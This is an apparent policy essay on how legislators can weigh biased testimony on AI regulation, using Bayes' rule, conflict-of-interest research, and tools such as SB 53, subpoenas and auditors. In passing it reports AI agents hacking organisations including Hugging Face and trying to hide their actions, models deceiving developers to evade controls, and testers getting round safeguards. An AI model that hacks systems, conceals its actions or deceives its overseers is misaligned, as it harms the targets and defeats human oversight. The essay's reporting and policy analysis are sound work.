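A desire for publicity is a poor explanation for this record on its own, because a company doesn't need to draft audit duties or cancel a release to get publicity. The theory that large developers want to burden start-ups fits Altman's 2023 licensing proposal better than Anthropic's 2026 bill, and even Altman wanted to exempt small companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved most like companies that take the danger seriously but want to keep most of the control over when to stop. The positions of Google and Meta are less puzzling, since firms often prefer standards and existing regulators to new duties. Their reluctance doesn't show that they are less honest, or that the danger is smaller than Anthropic thinks.

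### Former employees

The most alarming testimony came from people who had left these companies. Coxon told the New York council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI, which could end in human extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said there was a "reasonably high chance" that American companies were building their own adversary in misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, asked for more transparency and slower development. He also testified in London. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists him on a panel with three other researchers, just before the companies' panel.

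Former staff are good witnesses on how a company behaves. They may have seen whether managers listened to safety concerns and whether the company cut a test short to meet a deadline. When Coxon says that the companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", he is describing something he could observe, and his former colleagues can confirm or dispute it. But nobody can observe the chance of human extinction by working at Anthropic, and researchers outside the companies can assess much of the reasoning behind a forecast of it as well as he can.

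Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he could not describe its safety practices in 2026 from his own experience. Some insider evidence is second-hand. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI researcher told the committee about an Anthropic employee who considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. MPs would have needed to hear from that employee to learn what the figure meant and where it came from.

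These witnesses had less obvious reasons to mislead than the companies did. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to go public. These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be wrong about the future.

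They have gained something too. Coxon became one of the best-known advocates of AI regulation within weeks, and Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that probably gets more attention when danger seems close. One of the New York bills would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that companies incur, which would give future insiders a financial reason to report violations but not to predict extinction.

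Legislators also choose whom to invite. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon appeared at the request of Menin, who wanted to pass a package of AI bills. People who resign in alarm are more willing to testify than people who are content, so three alarmed witnesses could come from an industry where 1% of staff agree with them or from one where most do.

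The silence of other employees is no better a guide to what they think. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that former employees told MPs about contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and although the two sides dispute the reason, the firings may have made their colleagues more cautious. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps in British law.

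The former employees and some of their old bosses agree that the danger is serious. Amodei's 25% is lower than Coxon's "more likely than not", but both are far higher than most people would accept from any other product. The estimates are not independent, because the two men worked at the same company and probably relied on much of the same research. But Coxon's testimony weakens the theory that talk of catastrophe is only marketing, since he no longer has a product to sell. He might still own shares in Anthropic, and a committee could ask him whether he does.

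## How much weight testimony should carry

After working out what a witness stands to gain, a legislator still has to decide how far the testimony should change her mind. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a belief in the light of evidence, reduces this to two estimates: how probable the statement was if the claim is true, and how probable it was if the claim is false. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and then

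odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance of being true is odds of 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the witness was equally likely to say the same thing whether the claim was true or false.

### A worked example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI safety bill would drive developers out of her state. A trade association testifies that it would. Its members dislike the bill in any case, so she judges that the association would give this warning 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the testimony raises her odds from 0.25 to about 0.30 and her probability from 20% to about 23%.

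She would have learned much more if the association had told her that developers would stay. She estimates that it would say this 5% of the time if the bill would drive them out and 20% of the time if it would not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.25, and her belief that the bill would drive developers out would fall to 6%.

Before the hearing, she has an 83% chance of hearing the warning, which would raise her estimate to 23%. Without the warning, her estimate would fall to 6%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 20%, where she started. So she can't expect hearings to raise or lower her estimate on average. If industry hearings nearly always leave her much more worried about a bill, she is giving predictable warnings too much weight.

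Suppose a legislator thinks an industry warning has a 20% chance of being correct, and each independent letter giving that warning multiplies her odds by 1.19. Independent letters from five associations would raise her estimate to 37%. But if all five associations rely on one study that they commissioned together, the last four letters add no evidence, and her estimate should rise only to 23%.

Suppose she also starts with a 20% belief in a separate claim, that users can easily talk a company's chatbot out of its safety rules. The company then admits this. She thinks a company would do so 30% of the time if the claim were true and only 5% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 6 and her belief rises to 60%. But if the company expects the resulting regulation to hurt a rival more than itself, it has a reason to exaggerate the fault. If that raises the chance of a false admission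 from 5% to 20%, her belief rises to only 27%.

| Statement | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association warns that developers will leave | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Association says they will stay | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Five associations warn, citing one study | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Five associations warn independently | 77% | 33% | 2.36 | 37% |
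| Company admits a fault | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| Company admits a fault that would also hurt a rival | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |

She can only guess at these percentages, but a rough guess is good enough for the association's warning. If the association would give the warning 60% of the time when it was false, instead of 80%, her belief would be 28%, and at 95% it would stay at 20%. Her response to the admission depends far more on her guess, so a committee with limited time should spend more of it examining the motives behind surprising statements than those behind predictable ones.

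Whether the testimony matters depends on the decision. Suppose the bill would prevent $300 million of harm on average, and its only downside is the risk of losing the developers, which would cost the state $1 billion. The bill is then worth passing as long as the chance of losing them is below 30%. Testimony from five independent associations would push the legislator's estimate above 30% and change her vote, but testimony from one association, or from five relying on the same study, would not.

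### Questions to ask about a statement

The most useful number to estimate is the false-alarm rate, which is how often the witness would make the statement if it were false. It is high when the statement serves the witness and usually low when the statement hurts the witness, so a legislator can begin by asking which of these is the case. The answer can differ within one submission. If a manufacturer says that a safety test costs $2 million and catches most faults, the cost figure helps its case against the test, but the claim about catching faults doesn't.

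Testimony deserves more weight when someone can check it. Suppose a developer backs up the association's warning with a signed lease on an office in another state, which takes effect only if the bill passes. The legislator might expect to see such a lease 20% of the time if the bill would drive developers out and 2% of the time if it would not. That likelihood ratio of 10 would raise her estimate of the chance that the bill would drive developers out from 20% to 71%. She would still want to know whether the office was for the whole company or only a few salespeople.

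A speaker's past forecasts can replace some of the guesswork, provided the legislator also looks at the times the speaker gave no warning. Suppose the association testified on 12 earlier bills that became law. It warned that developers would leave after six of them, and they left after three. No developers left after the six bills it gave no warning about. The association therefore warned about all three harmful bills and three of the nine harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Its next warning has a likelihood ratio of about 3 and raises the legislator's estimate of the chance that developers will leave to 43%.

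If the association had warned about all 12 bills, it would still have been right about the same three, but its warnings would not have helped legislators pick them out. Twelve bills are a small sample, and records this complete are rare. Industry's cost forecasts have a long enough record to justify roughly halving a firm's own figure, but forecasts that companies will leave a state have a much shorter one.

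A speaker may also face consequences for a false statement. If the association knew that the same committee would question it about the forecast in two years, it might give a false warning only 40% of the time. Its warning would then raise her estimate to 37%, as much as warnings from five independent associations that faced no such questions. The prospect of questioning deters the association only if it cares what the committee will think of it in two years.

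To judge how independent pieces of testimony are, a legislator should count the studies and data sets behind them, not the letters. Two associations that hired different consultants may still have given them the same survey of members. Their letters together are then worth more than one letter but less than two independent ones, and she needs to see the survey to judge how much more. She should be equally careful with testimony from a charity that the industry funds.

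She should also ask whether the statement is a factual claim or a judgement about the public interest, because Bayes' rule applies only to claims that are true or false. "Developers will leave" is a factual claim, but "this bill is bad for the state" is partly a judgement that she has to make herself.

### When a new result comes in

After the association's warning, the legislator thinks there is a 23% chance that her bill would drive developers away. A neighbouring state then passes a very similar law, and two years later no large developer has left. She thinks this outcome had a 30% chance if her bill would drive developers away, since companies can be slow to move, and a 90% chance if it would not. The likelihood ratio is one third, which lowers her estimate to 9%. If a large developer had left, the ratio would have been seven (70% to 10%), her estimate would have risen to 68%, and she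 would have voted against the bill.

The order in which she hears the evidence makes no difference, because she multiplies by the same ratios. But she must not count any of it twice. If she had read the association's warning in a newspaper before settling on 20%, she learned nothing new from it at the hearing.

If the association predicted an exodus from the neighbouring state too, the result shows that this was another false alarm, and she should give its next warning a little less weight.

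A result from a milder law should change her estimate less. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco under California's SB 53. Suppose she thought they had an 80% chance of staying under SB 53 if a heavier bill would drive them out, and a 95% chance if it wouldn't. Learning that they stayed would then lower her estimate of the chance that the heavier bill would drive them out, from 23% to 20%.

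### How well people discount biased advice

Few people do these sums, and experiments suggest that a warning about a conflict of interest is a poor substitute. In the best-known study, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of jars of coins with an adviser's help. According to Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, the 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon undergraduates who kept the role of adviser or estimator through six rounds. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

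Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of this conflict of interest, estimators saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser earned money. In the other version, they didn't know this.

| Average per jar | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
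|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers inflated their suggestions by another $4, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

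The evidence is strong that advisers exaggerated more and estimators made larger errors with disclosure. The evidence on earnings is weaker, because the difference between the two conflict groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The jars also make the results harder to interpret, because even advisers rewarded for accuracy undervalued the coins. Inflated advice happened to offset that, so the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly the true average of $18.16, but individual guesses were still further off than without disclosure.

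A follow-up with 261 people avoided this problem by using the sale prices of local houses, which advisers could judge fairly well. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000. Sunita Sah repeated the main study from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), which also used house prices, and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. As in the original, she found little or no sign that recipients discounted the advice more after a disclosure. When Sah pooled the two studies, recipients who had been told of the conflict ended up with less money.

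Other experiments found otherwise. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts* reports that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and in some studies disclosure reduced bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to catch. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true answer, so anything outside it was plainly false, and in one experiment recipients could have liars punished automatically. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but readers can compare the designs. If they are right, disclosure should help more with a claim about a bill's text than with a forecast that developers will leave, because a witness can always say the forecast was reasonable at the time.

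The wording of a disclosure matters too. People may take the disclosure of an interest as a sign of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that recipients discounted advice more when advisers also had to say that the law required them to disclose. Sah's *The paradox of disclosure* (2023) describes how a disclosure can reduce trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation.

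Share trading offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Stockbrokers' analysts have reasons to recommend a company's shares, especially when their firm belongs to a bank that is helping to sell them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange data to see which investors allowed for these incentives. Their 2004 working paper covers trades from 1993 to 2002 and attributes large trades to institutions and small ones to individuals. Only 4.5% of recommendations were negative, so "hold" was in practice bad news. Small traders bought after a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold", while large traders did not buy after a "buy" and sold after a "hold".

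Large traders also gave less credit to positive recommendations from analysts whose banks had a stake, while small traders treated all analysts alike. Part of the reason is that finding out who had a stake took effort. But even without knowing anything about a particular bank, small traders could still have seen that analysts almost never said "sell". In a companion paper, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that small traders followed analysts' recommendations but not their earnings forecasts, although anyone can check a forecast against the company's next results.

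Institutions have specialist staff and make similar decisions often enough to learn from their mistakes. A legislator who hears from an industry twice in a term and rarely finds out whether its forecasts came true is more like the small trader.

People do react strongly when a researcher asks them directly about a conflict of interest. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) described research findings to economists and members of the US public, then revealed a conflict and asked how it affected their trust. Trust fell by 28% on average. Payment size mattered surprisingly little, with a $10,000 consulting fee reducing trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. Control over the evidence mattered more. Trust fell by 52% if a company that supplied the data could review the paper before publication, but rose by 12% if the company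 had given up that right.

Barrios and colleagues compared one of these reactions with a Bayesian benchmark. They used an earlier study in which all the papers by central bank staff, but only half of those by outsiders, found that a central bank policy raised output. They calculated that a rational reader who learned of such a tie should reduce trust by about 16%. Trust fell by 14.5% in the nearest case in their survey, but the two figures are less comparable than they look. That case involved a former expert witness for the US Justice Department, and 14.5% is the average of an 8% fall when the description mentioned no payment and a 21% fall when it did.

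### The sponsorship effect in medical research

The best measurements of how far a financial stake shifts the evidence itself come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

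The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). A committee that checked only whether an industry study used good methods could therefore miss the bias.

A factor of 1.27 can greatly reduce how much weight a favourable study deserves. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials favour 90% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. A favourable independent result is then three times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't. Overall, 60% of independent trials are favourable, so a factor of 1.27 would raise the figure for sponsored trials to about 76%. If all the extra favourable results came from drugs that don't work, sponsored trials would favour 62% of those drugs, and the ratio would drop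 from 3 to about 1.4. Someone who initially gave a drug a 20% chance of working would raise that to 43% after a favourable independent trial, but only to 27% after a favourable sponsored one.

The calculation assumes that companies and outsiders test equally good drugs, which the Cochrane comparison cannot establish. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was the sponsor.

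Most of the effect came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors had designed their trials to favour their own drugs, at least in ways she could observe.

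These studies were randomised trials, which leave researchers relatively little freedom. When Barrios and colleagues combined 53 medical articles on sponsorship, the odds of a finding that suited the sponsor were 1.26 times as high in sponsored randomised trials as in others. In observational studies, where researchers make more choices about what to compare, the odds were 22 times as high. That second figure is extreme and had little effect on the overall result of 1.39, but one would expect a larger difference in observational studies. Most studies that companies send to legislators, such as forecasts of cost or job losses, give the analyst at least as much choice as an observational study does.

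Expert medical advice resembles testimony more than a clinical trial does. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, found that documents by people with financial ties to a manufacturer were 1.26 times as likely to recommend its product. They warn that other differences between the documents may explain part of this. Nobody has comparable figures for statements to legislatures, so the medical results are better evidence that sponsorship has an effect than of how large that effect would be in a hearing.

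### Arguments and their sources

Some people object to all of this on principle, because an argument's validity does not depend on who makes it. If a chip makers' association says that an export rule would count the same chip twice, officials can read the rule and check, and the association's motives are then irrelevant. The same goes for a proof, a quotation from a statute or a sum. Dismissing a sound argument because a company made it is a mistake in reasoning, and Bayes' rule does not justify it. The likelihood ratio of a statement matters when the listener has to rely on the speaker's word.

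Doctors have had this dispute about drug trials. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues showed 269 internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, varying the rigour of the methods and the source of funding. According to BioCentury (2012), the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after an equally rigorous one funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that doctors should judge a study by its design and not by its sponsor. A post on the journal's blog, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), took the doctors' side.

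Drazen's rule works for a single trial if the reader can see all the others. Suppose a company shows a committee a genuine certificate that its product passed a safety test. Safe products pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and would raise the committee's belief that the product is safe from 20% to 53%. If the company ran the test five times and showed only the best result, an unsafe product would have had a 67% chance of passing at least once. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, and the belief should rise only to 27%. The certificate is equally valid in both cases, so the committee needs to know how many other results the company has.

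Legislators also can't fully check most arguments. A forecast that a bill will drive away developers may be logical but still depend on an assumption about relocation costs that only the companies can confirm. The source of the forecast matters only for judging that assumption.

### Honest firms and lost expertise

Too much suspicion can also lead a legislator to the wrong vote. Suppose the association is unusually scrupulous and would give a false warning only 10% of the time. Its warning should raise her estimate of the risk from 20% to 70%, which is more than enough to change her vote. If she assumes the usual false-warning rate of 80%, her estimate rises only to 23%, and she helps pass a bill that will probably drive developers out of her state. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports a related "disclosure penalty" in six experiments with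 1,766 people, in which advisers who gave good advice still lost trust when they had to reveal a conflict.

The doctors in the study by Kesselheim and colleagues may have made this mistake. They marked down large, well-designed trials as well as poor ones, and the researchers thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). But Dutch psychiatrists in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found a trial equally credible whether or not they knew industry had funded it, and *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* reports no evidence of a large effect among general practitioners. Doctors who saw similar disclosures discounted heavily in one experiment and hardly at all in the others, and these reactions can't both be right for the same kind of trial.

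Suspicion hurts honest firms, which is a reason to estimate each witness's false-alarm rate separately instead of discounting a whole industry's testimony equally. A scrupulous association can lower its estimated rate by sometimes telling a committee that a bill would do no harm. It can also show its evidence, which makes its reputation matter less. A new company that has no track record and must protect trade secrets can't easily do either, so legislators will trust it somewhat less than it deserves.

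Suspicious legislators can also discount testimony too much. Bias should move a witness's likelihood ratio towards 1, the point at which the statement is ignored. The ratio should fall below 1 only if the witness is more likely to make the statement when it is false. A legislator who decides that a bill must be good because the industry opposes it has broken this rule, since most industries would oppose a bad bill at least as strongly. The opposition is evidence that the bill would hurt the industry, which she probably knew already.

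### Advocacy groups and academics

A campaign group that wants the bill is biased too, and the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a safety group testifies that developers will stay, and that it would say so 95% of the time if they would stay and 80% of the time if they would leave. Alone, this testimony lowers the legislator's estimate of the chance that they would leave from 20% to 17%. If she also hears from the trade association, the two statements cancel out and her estimate returns to 20%, so the hearing is useful only if one of them brought something she could check.

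Interests that don't involve money are harder to measure. A campaigner may need a danger to be serious to keep donors, and a professor may have spent a career defending one theory. Bauer and colleagues (2025) discuss whether such interests should count as conflicts at all, since it may be a mistake to treat them like payments, but ignoring them may let biased work mislead policymakers. Evidence on their effects is limited. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite a study of 12 breast cancer guidelines, in which those with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening. With so few guidelines, chance could explain the difference, and radiologists might also know more about screening than other doctors.

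Economists surveyed by Barrios and colleagues treated academic reputation as a mild conflict of interest. They read about a paper on taxes and growth whose author had already written a book arguing that higher taxes help growth. Their trust in the paper fell by 5% if it agreed with the book and rose by 4% if it contradicted the book. They were considering whether the finding served the author's interest, but the changes were far smaller than those for money or control of data.

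Economists were less severe about colleagues in their own field. When the author of a paper on mergers had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a private company, competition economists reduced their trust by 23%, and financial economists by 39%. When the paper was about a trading strategy and the author was a financial consultant, financial economists were more forgiving. A committee that asks former industry staff to assess an industry's claims gets people who understand the subject, but they may be too easy on their old colleagues.

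## Ways for legislatures to get and check information

A legislator who can't judge how often a witness gives false warnings can try to get better evidence. Legislatures can punish false statements, demand documents, employ their own experts and protect employees who contradict their companies. These powers make it riskier to mislead legislators or give them facts that the witness did not select. But some also discourage honest testimony, and most are slow.

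### Oaths and penalties for false statements

Perjury requires an oath, but section 1001 of the US federal criminal code bans knowing, material false statements to any branch of government, sworn or unsworn (Holland & Knight, 2018). Senator Ted Stevens once refused to let oil executives take the oath at a hearing, according to MPR News' *Perjury and the U.S. Congress* (2010), but they may still have been liable under section 1001 if they lied.

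Within Congress, the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* limits section 1001 to administrative matters, including legally required submissions, and to investigations or reviews under a committee's authority. A trade association's unsolicited letter on a bill may fall outside both.

Only six people had been convicted of perjury or related charges before Congress since the 1940s, according to a 2007 study cited in Time's *What Happens When You Lie To Congress?*. Prosecutors spent almost a decade and several million dollars on the case against the baseball player Roger Clemens, which ended in a mistrial and then an acquittal, according to Verdict's *Will Director of National Intelligence James Clapper Be Prosecuted for Lying* (2013). Convictions may be rare because few witnesses lie, or because misleading testimony is hard to prosecute. A lawyer quoted by Time says it is difficult,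 if not impossible, to prosecute a misleading answer that has an arguably truthful reading.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The word "misleading" could cover half-truths that perjury law misses, and the ban isn't limited to statements made to legislators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a similar ban on false claims by large developers about following their own safety frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

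The maximum penalty is $1 million. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the state will catch a false statement and impose the full penalty, the expected penalty is $100,000. That is a weak deterrent if the statement could defeat a bill that would cost the company $10 million, although the risk of bad publicity might also deter it.

The ban may also discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all, as a reader argues in a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The good-faith exemption reduces this danger, but a cautious lawyer might still advise silence. SB 53 partly prevents that by requiring companies to publish certain information.

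### Required documents and incident reports

A committee can subpoena documents and hold people who refuse to comply in contempt. Members of the minority party usually have to rely on letters instead. In August 2026, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking for more information about incidents in which the companies' models had hacked other organisations. MeriTalk reports that 23 members told Anthropic it had not yet released the relevant logs.

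OpenAI replied on 31 August. In October, 20 House Democrats complained that the reply had omitted a warning from two employees, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Citing The New York Times, the Democrats wrote that the executives had responded that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

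The omission may not have been deliberate, and it matters what the first letter asked. But a company can choose what to include in a voluntary reply, and a subpoena for every internal warning about monitoring would remove that choice. A request that broad can also produce more documents than a committee's staff can read. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised a wide range of investigations.

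When companies have a standing duty to report incidents, legislators don't have to know what to ask for, but what they learn depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. Before passing SB 53, legislators narrowed some of its categories to events that cause actual harm. Theft of a model or loss of control over one now counts only if it leads to death or injury. If 50 models escaped and only one escape hurt someone, the official count would be one.

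Another category in SB 53 covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done during the summer's hacks. A similar break-in might therefore count even if it injured nobody, but the developer would first have to decide whether it met the definition.

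A Senate bill from Mark Warner would have set a broader federal reporting duty, giving developers 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz blocked the bill on 29 September because he thought it gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department, Roll Call reports. The administration's AI task force may consider whether to make developers report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

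Required disclosure can expose trade secrets. SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redaction was warranted. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. This exemption protects companies but also prevents rivals and researchers from spotting errors in the reports.

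### What companies tell investors

Public companies in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, that lists the most significant risks to the company or its securities. A false or incomplete filing can lead to lawsuits, action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or criminal charges. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year, so companies have more reason to fear it than prosecution for misleading Congress.

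In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for AI terms in more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. To check the search, the researchers read a random sample of 385 matches and found two that were not about AI.

The SEC had repeatedly warned companies about their AI disclosures, and a company that lists every conceivable risk is harder to sue, so the increase doesn't show that companies found AI ten times as dangerous. In the 2024 filings, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many of the statements were generic or gave little detail about how the company was managing the risk.

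They also cite earlier research on mandatory disclosure in general, which found that companies often under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators stepped in. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity, companies wrote more about it, but researchers disagree about whether the quality of their disclosures improved.

Legislators can use these filings to check testimony. Suppose a legislator hears a trade association's warning and thinks there is a 23% chance that a bill would drive a large developer out of her state. She then finds that the developer's 10-K doesn't mention the bill. If she would expect that omission 20% of the time when the threat was real and 80% of the time when it was not, her estimate falls to 7%.

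The comparison works less well for dangers to the public. A company has to tell investors about risks to itself, but an accident might barely affect its share price if the victims could not recover their losses. Private companies also don't usually file 10-Ks. Senator Brian Schatz described AI companies as "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" and doubted that they would regulate themselves while doing so. Going public would at least bring them under these disclosure rules.

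### Experts on the public payroll

The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from the early 1970s until 1995. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the office, which consulted outside experts, including people from industry. Congress stopped funding it when a new Republican majority was cutting the legislature's own budget. Critics had complained that its reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. Congress's audit office, the GAO, now does some technology assessment.

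The office cost roughly $20 million a year, which is small compared with the stakes of a single large bill. In the earlier example, a bill would prevent $300 million of harm, but there was a 20% chance that developers would leave, which would cost the state $1 billion. The legislator should vote for the bill, but if the developers left, the state would be $700 million worse off than without it. Experts who could tell her for certain whether they would leave would therefore save the state $140 million on average. Even a one in seven chance of settling the question would be worth $20 million.

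That calculation holds only if the experts report in time and she listens. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, publishes mainly short briefings that outside experts review. Short briefings are easier to finish before a vote than long studies, but they can't examine a company's cost model as thoroughly. Any such office also depends on legislators for its budget, so it risks losing funding when it tells them something they don't want to hear.

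Government testing institutes can produce new evidence as well as interpret what companies provide. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and reported that testers could get round its safeguards. A legislator could give that finding more weight than a company's own assurance, because the institutes had no product to sell.

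The institutes still need access to the models. President Trump's June 2026 order asked companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but it ruled out using this voluntary scheme to create a licensing requirement. An earlier version had allowed up to 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The longer period would have given testers more time but could also have delayed useful products. Warner's bill would have required access at least 45 days before release.

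Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding for AI research. But many of the people qualified to do this work come from AI companies or may want to work for one later. Banning hires from industry would avoid the leniency experts can show towards their own field, but also exclude many of the people who know how the models work.

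### Auditors and who chooses them

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

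In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by the end of the month each would form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

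Companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and will presumably pay for the work.

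*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether that arrangement matters. The industrial plants in the study had to commission pollution audits. Under the usual system, they chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more accurately, and the plants then cut their pollution.

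The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a company can control an AI model. But the experiment is good evidence that an auditor from outside a company isn't necessarily independent of it.

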